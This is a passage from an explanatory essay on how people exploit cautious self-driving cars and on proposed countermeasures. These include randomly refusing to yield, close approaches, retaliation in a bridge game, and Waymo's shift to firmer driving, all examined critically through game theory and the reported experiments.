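Laboratory games are better at separating motives, though they can't measure how often people step in front of cars. The 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, whose results for two games appear earlier, included four standard games with a total of 1,013 participants. The table shows how many participants cooperated.

| Game | Decisions | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
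| Trust, first player | 201 | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 150 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so betraying the first player earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

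The Stag Hunt tests another explanation, that people like to beat machines. If both players cooperate, each gets 100 points. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50, and the partner gets nothing. Someone who cares mainly about winning should defect, while someone who wants as many points as possible should cooperate if they expect their partner to. The gap between 86 and 80 percent was not statistically significant. The participants were therefore much more willing to treat the AI badly when they gained from it than when it cost them money.

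The evidence is weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken than for second players in the Trust game. For the first two games, Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check only whether people cooperate less with AI. Two-tailed tests, which also check whether people cooperate more, would put both p-values just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The Trust game difference is easily large enough to be significant under either test.

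Even so, nobody could get hurt in these games, and the worst result in Chicken was zero points, whereas a pedestrian may end up in hospital. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people behave well in traffic partly to avoid angry looks, which a self-driving car can't give them. Passengers still can, so people may treat an occupied robotaxi better than an empty one.

Guilt may also affect whether people exploit cautious vehicles. In the later comparison by Karpus and colleagues, players in Japan treated humans and AI about equally. LMU's *Philosophy*, a university article about the study, reports that people in the West felt remorse after exploiting a human but not after exploiting a machine, while people in Japan felt equally guilty about both. Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might therefore become common in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. Games played for small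 sums are weak evidence for this. Drivers and pedestrians already take advantage of each other, and someone who feels guilty about delaying a taxi may still do it when they are late.

Evidence on language models is less clear. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on five games in which people knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They cooperated less than with a human, and offered less when splitting money, because they expected ChatGPT to be selfish. Karpus's participants, by contrast, expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human. The difference would matter on the road, where somebody who expects the car not to yield stays on the kerb. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, exploiting them may become normal.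 This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to tell people that an agent readily makes concessions and see whether they demand more from it than from a firm one.

### People who hesitate

Other evidence suggests that people are more cautious around automated cars than predicted. Camara and colleagues first asked people to act out a crossing as a board game, and then by walking towards each other in a laboratory. The participants cared more about saving time than about avoiding a collision, apparently because they saw the task as a game to win. Participants crossed more cautiously in a later virtual reality experiment, where a life-sized car approached from 40 metres away. In two further experiments, most participants didn't expect the car to stop in some of the situations.

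The comparison shows that a laboratory game can easily exaggerate people's boldness. It is weaker evidence against Millard-Ball, because the virtual car was designed to slow down when it yielded but never to stop completely. Participants who doubted that it would stop were right, and their caution doesn't show what they would do in front of a car that always stops.

Studies on real streets had similar results. Madigan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the driver was disguised as a car seat so that the car seemed empty. Pedestrians said afterwards that they had seen no driver, but most dealt with the car smoothly as long as it behaved predictably. In another study, a person sat behind a fake steering wheel while someone else drove. Pedestrians were less willing to cross in front of the slowing car when the supposed driver was reading a newspaper, probably because they took it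 for an ordinary car with an inattentive driver.

In a third experiment, a supposedly automated vehicle displayed information for pedestrians, but most of them still used its distance and speed to decide when to cross. If people normally decide this way, knowing that a car drives itself may change their behaviour less than the model assumes, at least until they have seen many such cars stop.

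## A vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield

People learn to rely on a car's caution by repeatedly watching it stop. If the car occasionally kept going, they could no longer be sure it would stop. In 2018, Fox and colleagues developed a model of such a car called Sequential Chicken, and in 2026 Soni and Fox ran it on a real vehicle while 27 volunteers walked across the vehicle's path.

In *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, Camara and Fox acknowledge that, under the model, a car that can only yield or drive on must be programmed to "deliberately collide with the pedestrian" in a small share of encounters. They call this undesirable and unethical, and look for something milder to replace the collision.

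### Squares, turns and seconds

In the game of chicken described earlier, each side chose only once. In Sequential Chicken, a pedestrian and a car approach the same point at right angles, each along a line of squares, and choose again on every turn. They choose simultaneously between SLOW, which moves a player forward one square, and FAST, which moves it two. Neither can steer, signal or stop.

The squares count down to the crossing point, so a player on square 3 has three to go. A crash happens if both players are on square 1 or 0 at the same time. The crash zone is two squares long because a FAST player could otherwise jump over it. The model again measures everything in seconds. Going SLOW loses a little time, and a crash counts as a much larger loss, C.

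To choose between SLOW and FAST, a player needs to know how much each possible next position is likely to cost. That depends on the positions that can follow it, and so on until somebody has passed or both have crashed. The calculation therefore runs backwards from the end. Let V(y, x) be the average losses of the two sides when the car is on square y, the pedestrian is on square x, and both play as well as they can. Then V(y, x) is the result of a one-turn game with four possible outcomes:

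| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | V(y−1, x−1) | V(y−1, x−2) |
| **Car FAST** | V(y−2, x−1) | V(y−2, x−2) |

Any time lost on the turn itself is added. The result of the one-turn game is what each side loses on average at the game's Nash equilibrium. A program can start with the last squares, where the losses are known, and work outwards. This only works if every encounter ends. Two players who both stopped could wait forever, so the model doesn't let them stop. For the same reason, the car in the virtual reality experiment described earlier never stopped completely.

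### The last three squares, by hand

Suppose both players are on square 3, a turn lasts one second, and a crash counts as a 3-second loss. A player who goes SLOW falls one square behind, a distance that takes half a second to cover at full speed.

When the pedestrian and the car are both on square 3, if the pedestrian goes FAST and the car SLOW, the pedestrian reaches square 1 and the car square 2. On the next turn both go FAST, and the pedestrian leaves the crash zone as the car enters it. The car has lost half a second. If both instead go FAST on the first turn, they crash on square 1. If both go SLOW, they reach square 2 together. Every move from there takes them both into the crash zone, so they lose half a second and still crash.

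| | Car SLOW | Car FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian SLOW** | Both lose 3.5 | Pedestrian loses 0.5, car loses 0 |
| **Pedestrian FAST** | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 0.5 | Both lose 3 |

Let q be the probability that the car goes SLOW. On average, the pedestrian loses 3.5q + 0.5(1 − q) by going SLOW and 3(1 − q) by going FAST. The two losses are equal when q is 5/12, or about 42 percent. By symmetry, the pedestrian also goes SLOW 42 percent of the time, and each side loses 1.75 seconds on average.

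As in the one-move game, there are two other equilibria, in which one side always yields and the other always goes. But two identical players who can't communicate have no way to agree on which should yield. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Fox's model deals with this. The model discards such lopsided equilibria where possible, mixes the remaining ones in equal parts, and then repeatedly adjusts each player's strategy to the other's until neither changes. In the three-square game, this leaves only the 42 percent solution.

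The loss on square 3 can then be used to work out square 4, then square 5, and so on. If both players start on square 7 and neither yields, they pass through squares 5 and 3. Each player has a 26 percent chance of going SLOW on square 7, 37 percent on square 5 and 42 percent on square 3.

Yielding becomes more likely because the average loss from refusing grows. If both go FAST on square 7, they still have two turns to avoid a crash, and their average loss is 1.1 seconds. If both go FAST on square 5, the average loss is 1.75 seconds, and on square 3 it is the full 3 seconds. Neither side ever yields with certainty, because if the car were sure to go SLOW on some square, the pedestrian would always go FAST there.

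Crashes are common in this example because the penalty for one is so small. With C at 100 seconds, as in Soni and Fox's vehicle, and a start on square 15, a pedestrian who never slowed down would crash in about 8 of every 1,000 encounters. If both sides followed the model, between 3 and 4 encounters in 1,000 would end in a crash. Soni and Fox describe the chance of yielding as rising towards one half. In this small version with C at 100, it rises to about 60 percent partway through the approach and then falls back to one half.

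### Twenty-seven people and a very slow vehicle

The experiment used OpenPodcar2, a small research vehicle that carries one passenger. A camera at the front tracks the pedestrian, and twice a second the software estimates when the vehicle and the pedestrian will each reach the point where their paths cross. If they would get there at about the same time, the software looks up the probabilities for their positions and uses them to choose SLOW or FAST at random. SLOW halves the vehicle's speed.

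For this to work, Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the images used by the ordinary navigation software, which also disabled the software's protection against hitting them. The experimenter therefore sat in the vehicle and held down a handle that cut the power immediately when released. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace. To slow participants by a similar ratio, they told participants to take small steps and put one foot on each floor tile.

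Each participant had to complete 20 crossings, which took one to two minutes each. Crossing faster let them finish sooner, which gave them a real reason to save time. Participants were told that the vehicle would change its speed like a human driver, either to let them pass or to try to pass first. They were also told that the person on board would stop it if a participant was in danger, in which case the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

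In 572 of the 5,773 recorded data points, the pedestrian and the vehicle were in conflict, meaning that they were on course to meet. The pedestrian went first in 57 percent of these conflicts and the vehicle in 43 percent. The experimenter helped to produce this split by starting the vehicle closer to the crossing point after the pedestrian won and further away after the vehicle won. This created more conflicts to study, but it also pushed the result towards an even split, whatever rule the vehicle followed. The split is therefore not good evidence that random refusals won the vehicle a fair share of the road.

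The timing of people's decisions is more informative. Four metres from the crossing point, hardly anyone had yielded. By the end, nearly everyone had, unless the vehicle had yielded first. The curve in between is close to the model's until the last metre, where the model predicts that people yield about half the time, but almost all of them did. This may be because players in the model can't stop, as in the three-square game, so one who goes SLOW at the last moment may still crash, whereas a real pedestrian can stand still.

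The match doesn't show that people were weighing probabilities. Someone who walks on, watches whether the vehicle slows down, and gives up once it gets too close would produce a similar curve. Soni and Fox also didn't test a vehicle that always yielded, or one that was firm but not random, so their experiment can't show that the random refusals made people yield more often.

### Why a crash cost only three seconds

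The model fitted people's behaviour best when a crash counted as a loss of 3 seconds. Soni and Fox call this surprisingly small, and suggest that people may have trusted the person on board to stop the vehicle. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second would also be unlikely to hurt anyone. The 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of having the vehicle close by, because the model counts a crash whenever both players are in the same square, even if they don't touch.

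Earlier experiments support the idea that the setting matters. Camara, Cosar and colleagues had nine pairs of people walk towards the same point from 6 metres away, as if heading for their office entrance in a busy area. Tracking errors left only 14 usable games from six pairs. According to *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, pairs of walkers tracked this way treated a collision as about as bad as a 3-second delay, while people facing a virtual car treated it as almost infinitely bad.

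The gap between 3 seconds and the controller's 100 also affects deterrence. With half a second at stake, the threshold T/C is one encounter in 200 for someone who equates a crash with a 100-second delay, but one in six for someone who equates it with a 3-second delay. A car that overestimates how much people fear a crash will therefore refuse to yield too rarely to deter them.

Soni and Fox suggest that future controllers could adapt to the values inferred from people's behaviour. But if people became bolder because they trusted the car not to hit them, the controller would infer that they didn't mind crashes much. It would then have to refuse to yield more often, making the car more dangerous as people's trust in it grew.

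### Testing the person with the handle

The experimenter had to let go of the handle three times. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and wouldn't have behaved so aggressively without this safety feature. They knew the vehicle might refuse to yield, but they also knew somebody would stop it before it hit them, so its refusal was no threat.

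The same would happen on a public road if a car randomly refused to yield but still had reliable emergency braking. Someone who knew about the braking could ignore the threat. Without the braking, the threat would be credible, but the car could hit a person it had detected in time to stop.

Three emergency stops in 540 crossings is a low rate, and every participant had read about the person on board. Most people evidently don't exploit a guarantee just because they know it exists. But in the experiment a stop meant a failed crossing, and each person met the vehicle only 20 times. A commuter who meets the same kind of car every morning has more time to learn how late it will brake and, unlike the participants, gets across the road when it does.

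### Discomfort in place of collisions

As a milder substitute, Camara and Fox suggest that the car come uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it. They draw on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished an intimate zone of up to 0.45 metres around a person, a personal zone of up to 1.2 metres, a social zone of up to 3.6 metres, and a public zone beyond that. In the model, a car that enters one of the inner zones imposes a small penalty on the person, and it can do this far more often than it could cause a collision.

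A close approach deters people only if they dislike it more than waiting. If stepping out saves someone 5 seconds and they dislike a close approach only as much as losing 3 seconds, they'll step out even if the car comes close every time. So if the 3 seconds in the experiment were entirely discomfort, a close approach could deter someone from stepping out to save half a second, but not to save 5 seconds.

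To explain where the discomfort comes from, Camara and Fox calculate when a pedestrian has to trust the car. Let v be the car's speed in metres per second, t its reaction time, and μ the friction between its tyres and the road. The car can't stop in time if it is closer than

v·t + v²/(2μ · 9.8)

metres. If the pedestrian has a reaction time of s and a walking speed of u, and the car is w metres wide, the pedestrian can get across without any help from the car only if it is further away than

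v·s + w·v/u

metres. Take a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 5 metres per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4, reaction times of one second for both, and μ at 0.7. The first distance is then about 7 metres and the second about 11. In between, the car can still prevent a collision but the pedestrian can't, and Camara and Fox call this area the trust zone.

The calculated zone for a car moving at walking speed matched the size of Hall's social zone to within 4 percent. A later version that allowed for other directions of approach reduced the error to 1 percent. These results compare a formula with distances that Hall had already measured, so they don't show that people who experience a close approach are less likely to step out the next time. The people who yielded in the last metre of Soni and Fox's experiment may have felt uncomfortable, but they may also have just wanted to avoid being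 hit.

If this explanation is right, the penalty could wear off. People who feel uneasy in the trust zone because they depend on the car's brakes should feel less uneasy after seeing the brakes work many times. The people with the most experience of the car would then be the hardest to deter. Driving close to people on purpose also leaves less room for error if someone stumbles.

Deliberately making pedestrians uncomfortable also raises ethical problems. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* compares it to a 2014 controversy in which Facebook showed some users negative news without their consent to see how it affected their mood. Pedestrians haven't agreed to let a taxi company make them uncomfortable either, and some may have stepped into the street by mistake.

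### Five collisions in a million

Real collisions can be defended only if they are extremely rare. If the car refuses to yield only about five times in a million, the threshold worked out earlier, the risk to a pedestrian who steps out once is tiny. But if a million people step out in front of a fleet following this rule, its cars will hit about five of them by design.

A defender can reply that the threat would deter most people, so far fewer than a million would step out. But those left in the road would then mostly be people who can't weigh the risk or act on it, including anyone who has fallen or whose wheelchair is stuck. Most of them wouldn't be trying to exploit the vehicle's caution.

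The car could try to recognize people who can't get out of the way and always stop for them. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* discusses predicting behaviour from age, gender or clothing, and warns that this is a form of prejudice that may conflict with equality law. The car would also sometimes fail to recognize these people and drive at them. Anyone who learned which signs the software used could fake them, for example by pretending to limp.

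If a car that always tries to stop still fails more than five times in a million, for example on a wet road, those failures already provide all the deterrence the formula requires, so deliberate refusals are unnecessary. If people step out anyway, they either don't know about risks of this size or ignore them. The designer would then have to make the car refuse more often until people noticed. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million people stepping out would mean a thousand collisions.

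*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* adds that the law might treat a death caused by such a rule as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than an accident. Manufacturers would then have a strong reason to design the rule so that the vehicle never actually hits anyone, but informed pedestrians wouldn't believe the threat.

### Whether the stronger side yields less

Soni and Fox write that when a crash would be worse for the pedestrian than for the car, the stronger side becomes less likely to yield, while the weaker side's chance of yielding stays the same. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* instead says that the weaker side yields more often. It concludes that buying a heavy car can be rational for someone in a hurry, because others will get out of its way, and suggests taxes to prevent an arms race.

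The mixed equilibrium of the one-move game gives a different result from both. Each side's chance of going depends on the other side's losses, so the car yields more often when the pedestrian is more fragile. If each side loses 5 seconds by waiting and the equivalent of 100 seconds in a crash, both go 5 percent of the time. If the pedestrian's loss in a crash rises to 1,000 seconds, the pedestrian still goes 5 percent of the time, but the car goes only 0.5 percent of the time, because a much smaller risk of a crash is enough to make going and waiting equally good for the pedestrian.

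The three-square game works the same way. If the pedestrian's penalty for a crash is 30 seconds instead of 3, the car's chance of going SLOW rises from 42 to 49 percent, while the pedestrian's stays at 42.

The published claims may depend on how the model selects among equilibria when the players differ. If it moves towards the equilibrium in which the car always goes and the pedestrian always waits, the stronger side prevails, as most people would expect when a lorry meets somebody on foot. But the pedestrian then waits because the car is certain to go, so the result does not depend on randomness.

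### Firm without being random

If pedestrians wait because they are certain the car won't yield, a car that refuses to yield under a fixed rule might deter them just as well as one that refuses at random. *Arusha perpetual chicken*, an informal forum post about driving in the Tanzanian city of Arusha, describes how this works between human drivers. A driver commits by speeding up early enough for the others to see that he can no longer stop, and they give way.

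An autonomous car that visibly holds its speed, as suggested earlier, would do something similar. It should deter people who are still deciding whether to step out, and its behavior is easier to read than that of a car that may pick a new speed at random every half second. Participants in Camara and Fox's virtual reality experiments preferred a car that made its decisions quickly, but that was a preference about driving style and doesn't show that such a car would deter anyone from stepping out.

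A firm car is vulnerable to pedestrians who commit themselves too. Someone who walks into the road while looking at a phone can't respond to the car's speed, so only the car can still prevent a collision. If it brakes, people can learn that stepping out early enough without looking up always works. If it never brakes, it hits everyone who steps out without looking, whereas the random car hits only a few of them. A fixed rule can therefore deter people who fully know it only if the car would hit them or if stepping out has some other downside for them.

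An experiment could test how many people would force a car to brake by crossing in front of it. Researchers could give one group a vehicle that always yields, a second group one that holds its speed until it has to brake, and a third group one that chooses at random whether to yield, then have each group cross hundreds of times. If the second group kept waiting even after learning that their vehicle always brakes in the end, there would be little reason to build the random one.

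## A virtual car that retaliates against bullying

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues at Brown University tried to deter bullying without hitting anyone. They programmed a virtual car to back off when a human driver pushed in front of it, then hold that driver up the next time they met. Nearly half of the people who bullied this car did so only once, while everyone who bullied a car that didn't retaliate did it again.

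### Punishing at the lowest cost

The method builds on the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a rule. The other, the follower, sees the rule and chooses the best response. The leader works out in advance how the follower would respond to each possible rule, and commits to the one that leaves the leader best off.

If the car is the leader in the game of chicken described earlier, it loses nothing by committing to go, because the pedestrian then waits. So in the Stackelberg equilibrium, the car always goes. This rule ignores who has priority, so the car ends up bullying pedestrians.

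Cooper and colleagues wanted a car that normally respects the right of way and punishes drivers who don't. The threat of punishment in later rounds can keep both sides of a repeated game cooperating, which game theorists call the folk theorem. But punishment usually harms the punisher too. For example, a car that blocks a bridge to delay another driver also delays its own passengers.

A Stackelberg punishment keeps this cost as low as possible. Among all the rules that hold the other driver's payoff at or below a cap, the car follows the one with the highest payoff for itself:

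maximize V_car(r, b(r)) subject to V_driver(r, b(r)) ≤ θ

Here r is the car's rule, b(r) is the driver's best response to it, each V is an average payoff, and θ is the cap.

As in Sequential Chicken, a program can find this rule by working backwards from the end of the game. For each position, it records the most the car can earn for each amount the driver might earn. At the starting position, it then picks the best result within the cap. Cooper and colleagues gave each car only four possible places (the start, just before the bridge, on the bridge and the finish) and let the cars take turns to move, up to ten times each. The game tree still has 2.6 million positions.

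### The one-lane bridge

In the experiment, 55 people in the United States played 20 rounds online. In each round, the participant's car and the automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had priority, and the participant's car started closer in half of the rounds. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side. A round lasted at most 26 seconds, by which time the payment had fallen to zero.

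The program produced different behaviour for the automated car depending on the cap.

| Cap on the driver's payoff | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Below 10 cents | Blocks: takes the bridge first and crosses slowly |
| 10 cents to just under 12 | Bullies: takes the bridge first and crosses quickly |
| 12 cents or more | Yields: lets the driver cross first |

The last row doesn't follow from the formula. Bullying holds the driver below 12 cents, so it also satisfies any higher cap, and Cooper and colleagues say that the car does best by bullying when there is no cap. The row makes sense if 12 cents is what the driver should receive, rather than the most they may receive.

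For the punishment, the researchers set the cap at 2 cents. The car then blocked the bridge for 18 seconds. Blocking it for the whole round would have been harsher but left both sides with nothing.

The 18 participants in the control group met a car that was always cautious. It tried to cross when it had priority but backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge. The other 37 met a car that behaved the same way until a participant bullied it. In the next round, it took the bridge regardless of who had priority and crossed slowly enough to limit that participant's earnings to 2 cents. It then returned to normal if the participant respected the right of way.

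### What an offender gains and loses

Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to cross when nothing is in the way. A participant who crosses immediately earns 11 cents, and one who first waits 4 seconds for the other car earns 9, so bullying gains 2 cents. In the next round, the offender has to wait 18 seconds before crossing in 4, and earns only 2 cents. Without the punishment, they would have earned 9 or 11 cents, depending on who had priority, so they lose 7 or 9 cents for the 2 they gained.

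If priority alternates between the two sides, a participant who always respects it earns $2.00 over 20 rounds. One who bullies the cautious car at every opportunity earns $2.20. Against the retaliating car, the same behaviour earns only $1.30, because each round that pays 11 cents is followed by one that pays 2 cents.

The car also loses money by punishing someone, since it earns about 4 cents if it leaves the bridge after 18 seconds, instead of 9 or 11. A human driver might decide that revenge wasn't worth the loss, but the software carries out the threat every time. Somebody can bully the car without being punished only in the last round, because no round follows it.

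### Who stopped and who carried on

About 15 percent of participants in each group never bullied the car, so they never experienced retaliation. Cooper and colleagues therefore compared only those who had bullied it at least once.

| | Cautious car | Retaliating car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

If retaliation had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than two of every thousand experiments (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round".

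More than half of the people who faced retaliation still bullied the car again. Most of them stopped after a few rounds, but the table doesn't show this because it counts someone who did it twice the same as someone who did it ten times. The comparison also slightly favours retaliation, because a car that takes the bridge first is hard to force back, so punished participants had fewer chances to bully it again. But this can hardly explain all 14 cases unless many of these people first bullied the car near the end.

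Participants also rated the fairness of their own driving and the car's. In the control group, 32 percent called their own driving fair and 91 percent called the car's fair, so many of them evidently knew they were taking advantage of the car. With the retaliating car, the figures were 73 percent and 85 percent. The drop from 91 to 85 percent was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that people resented the car for blocking them.

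### Why the rule had to be legible

The car retaliated for every offence in the next round, so one punishment was enough to reveal the rule. It also honked while somebody was bullying it and throughout the round in which it punished them, which helped to explain the punishment. Cooper and colleagues report anecdotally that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. They might have thought a car crawling across a bridge was faulty, and they would have had no reason to drive differently next time.

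A random threat is much harder to learn. If a car refuses to yield in 5 percent of encounters, 60 percent of people who push in front of it ten times will never see it refuse. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people learn such probabilities. In a driving simulator, 24 people each met two types of automated car at a junction, 15 times per type. Each type stopped with its own fixed probability, from 10 to 90 percent.

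The scoring rewarded people for stopping if the car stopped more than half the time. In theory, the car would do best by stopping only slightly more than half the time, since people would still stop for it. In practice, a car that stopped 60 percent of the time did worse than one that stopped 75 or 90 percent of the time, and worse than a car that always stopped would have done. People quickly learned what to expect from cars that stopped 10 or 90 percent of the time, but their estimates for the cars in between varied more.

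Other experiments seem to favour unpredictability. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), 55 people drove a simulated car alongside an automated one that tried to make them yield. They yielded at first, but over 36 encounters they learned to ignore or avoid it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues had 11 people repeatedly cross paths with a drone. One version of the drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance, and spent less time backing away.

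In a second experiment, with 20 people in a driving simulator, adding random noise to the automated car's movements did not preserve its influence, but accounting for how people would adapt did. People rated the car that accounted for adaptation as harder to predict.

The predictable drone, however, imposed no penalty on people who made it back away. With experience, they could learn how close they had to come to make it yield. In the bridge game, people learned that they would lose more than they gained by pushing in. Making a rule easy to learn can therefore help or harm the car, depending on whether the rule includes a penalty.

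The Brown experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the horn, because every retaliating car honked and no cautious car did. Participants' comments suggest that the delay mattered more, but a signal can change behaviour by itself. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people steer small robot cars over the internet, towards each other on a single road. The drivers took turns giving way in 5.3 percent of rounds without messages, and in 24.7 percent when they could send "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" A similar comparison for the bridge would need two more groups, one with a cautious car that honks and one with a silent car that retaliates.

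### Meeting the same car again

In the bridge game, the offender was certain to meet the same car in the next round, but a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may never meet it again. If bullying gains the offender 2 cents and retaliation costs them 7, the threat deters bullying only if retaliation follows more than two in seven offences (about 29 percent).

A fleet could improve the odds by sharing a record of offenders, so that any of its cars could retaliate for an offence against another. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes this as indirect reciprocity, in which individuals respond to what others report as well as to their own experience. In direct reciprocity, they respond only to their own experience. Indirect reciprocity requires keeping track of many reputations, which is probably easier for a fleet's computers than for human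 drivers. *Traffic Games*, a simulation of freeway traffic, includes indirect reciprocity and varies how likely drivers are to know each other. The lowest likelihood in that comparison is 25 percent, far higher than anyone could expect among drivers in a large city.

The fleet would also have to recognize offenders correctly. In the minibus footage from La Rochelle and Trikala, about 1 percent of interactions were deliberate tests. If software caught every test but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people, about half of the people it punished would be innocent. A number plate identifies a car but not its driver, so the fleet might punish an offender's husband or daughter. Pedestrians have no number plates, and a taxi company that kept a file of their faces would create a privacy problem.

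Even a correctly identified offender is hard to punish on most roads. Punishment was easy on the bridge because it had only one lane and nobody else was waiting. On a wider road, the offender could drive around the car. On a real bridge, if the car blocked the offender for 18 seconds, five drivers stuck behind would lose a combined 90 seconds. Blocking a road on purpose may also be illegal, as may honking all the way across a bridge.

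A milder option is to withhold favours, for example by no longer letting an offender merge when the car has priority. This would be easier to defend legally, but the penalty would be small. If a favour saves an offender about as much time as bullying does, losing it deters them only if this happens after almost every offence.

People might also treat a real car differently from one on a screen. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared remote-controlled robot cars with virtual ones and found that drivers communicated and reciprocated more with the physical cars. But when the cars steered around each other automatically, drivers became more self-interested, and this effect outweighed the benefit of realism. Both players were human, so the results don't show whether people would reciprocate with a driverless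 car.

### Responding to drivers as a group

Cars could also respond to how people drive in general, without identifying anyone. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) simulated drivers who gradually adopt whatever behaviour serves them best. If the automated cars always yielded, all the drivers eventually became aggressive. In one version, on a narrow road with gravel at the sides, this raised the risk of a crash from 7.8 to 10.9 in 10,000 encounters.

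With the payoffs in that version, aggressive driving is worthwhile only if the cars yield in more than about 74 percent of encounters. Zhang and colleagues therefore make the cars yield less often when more drivers are aggressive. If a tenth of drivers are aggressive, the cars yield in about 64 percent of encounters, and this share rises back towards 74 percent as drivers become more considerate.

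This avoids the need to recognize offenders, but considerate drivers also face cars that are less likely to yield because of how others behave. The penalty is more dangerous than a delay on a bridge, because a car that refuses to yield in this simulation ignores its safety distance.

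## Waymo's move to firmer driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars drive more firmly without making them punish anyone. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported that cars once known for extreme politeness had begun to put themselves first in San Francisco. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive".

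### What people noticed

The old politeness was most obvious at four-way stops. The first driver to arrive goes first, and in a tie the driver on the right has priority, though in practice the bolder driver often goes. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley recalls that a Waymo would always let the other driver go in a tie. Anyone who knew this could take the car's turn without risk.

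The cars also got stuck. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. She used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown. By late 2025 she thought they got around as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars closely enough to startle her.

Other people told Bindley about quicker starts and broken rules. A waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had passed its front, while he was still in the crosswalk. A driver following two Waymos through a tunnel saw both change lanes at the same time. Another San Franciscan had heard of a Waymo making a "California stop", slowing to a crawl at a stop sign without stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

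Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without making its cars firmer. One car waiting behind a delivery van is a nuisance, but hundreds doing so every day would hold up buses and other traffic. In his published remarks, he does not mention people taking advantage of the cars. Bindley, not Ludwick, compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being exploited.

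The change was gradual. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described it in June, six months before Bindley's article, and Bindley says in the podcast episode *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (The Journal, 2026) that it came through regular software updates. It was also incomplete. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos froze and blocked other cars because the traffic lights were out (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). In April 2026, a reporter who rode in one for Axios' *What you can expect from a driverless Waymo ride* (2026) compared the car to an overly cautious teenager taking a driving test.

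### Taking one's turn and breaking the rules

These reports mix legal and illegal driving. A Waymo that goes first at a four-way stop because it arrived first is using a right it always had, but one that rolls through a stop sign is breaking the law.

When a Waymo car takes its turn at a junction, it directly reduces what others can gain from its caution, because a driver who arrives second can no longer count on going first. Rolling through a stop sign may save the passengers a second or two, but neither that nor an illegal U-turn stops anyone from cutting the car off at the next junction.

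Rule-breaking could still deter people indirectly, by making them doubt that the car will stop, but this doubt would mostly affect pedestrians who have priority rather than those who exploit the car's caution. A pedestrian at a stop sign may wait when she should be able to cross, because the approaching car is still rolling. Someone who steps out in the middle of the block, where the car has priority, learns little from how it behaves at stop signs.

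Changing lanes without signalling is an exception. Bindley saw a Waymo do this in Pacific Heights. Human drivers sometimes do it on purpose, because a driver in the next lane who sees the signal may speed up to close the gap. Not signalling protects the gap by making the car harder to predict, and the driver in the next lane bears the risk. We don't know whether the Waymo did it for this reason.

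Some of the new behaviour has little to do with exploitation. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck that blocks a lane next to a double yellow line. Drivers may not cross the line, but they also may not obstruct traffic by waiting behind the truck. Human drivers go around it, and Waymos now do too. The delivery driver would have parked there whatever kind of car came next.

David Margines, another product manager at Waymo, defends the change by saying that an assertive driver is "more predictable" and does what other people on the road expect. This is true at a four-way stop, where most drivers expect a car to go on its turn and a car that keeps waiting causes confusion. Like the train mentioned earlier, a car that people expect to go is predictable without being exploitable. But Schreiber had got used to the old behaviour, and the new one caught him off guard. SFist adds that starting before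 a pedestrian has fully left the road is technically illegal, even though most human drivers do it.

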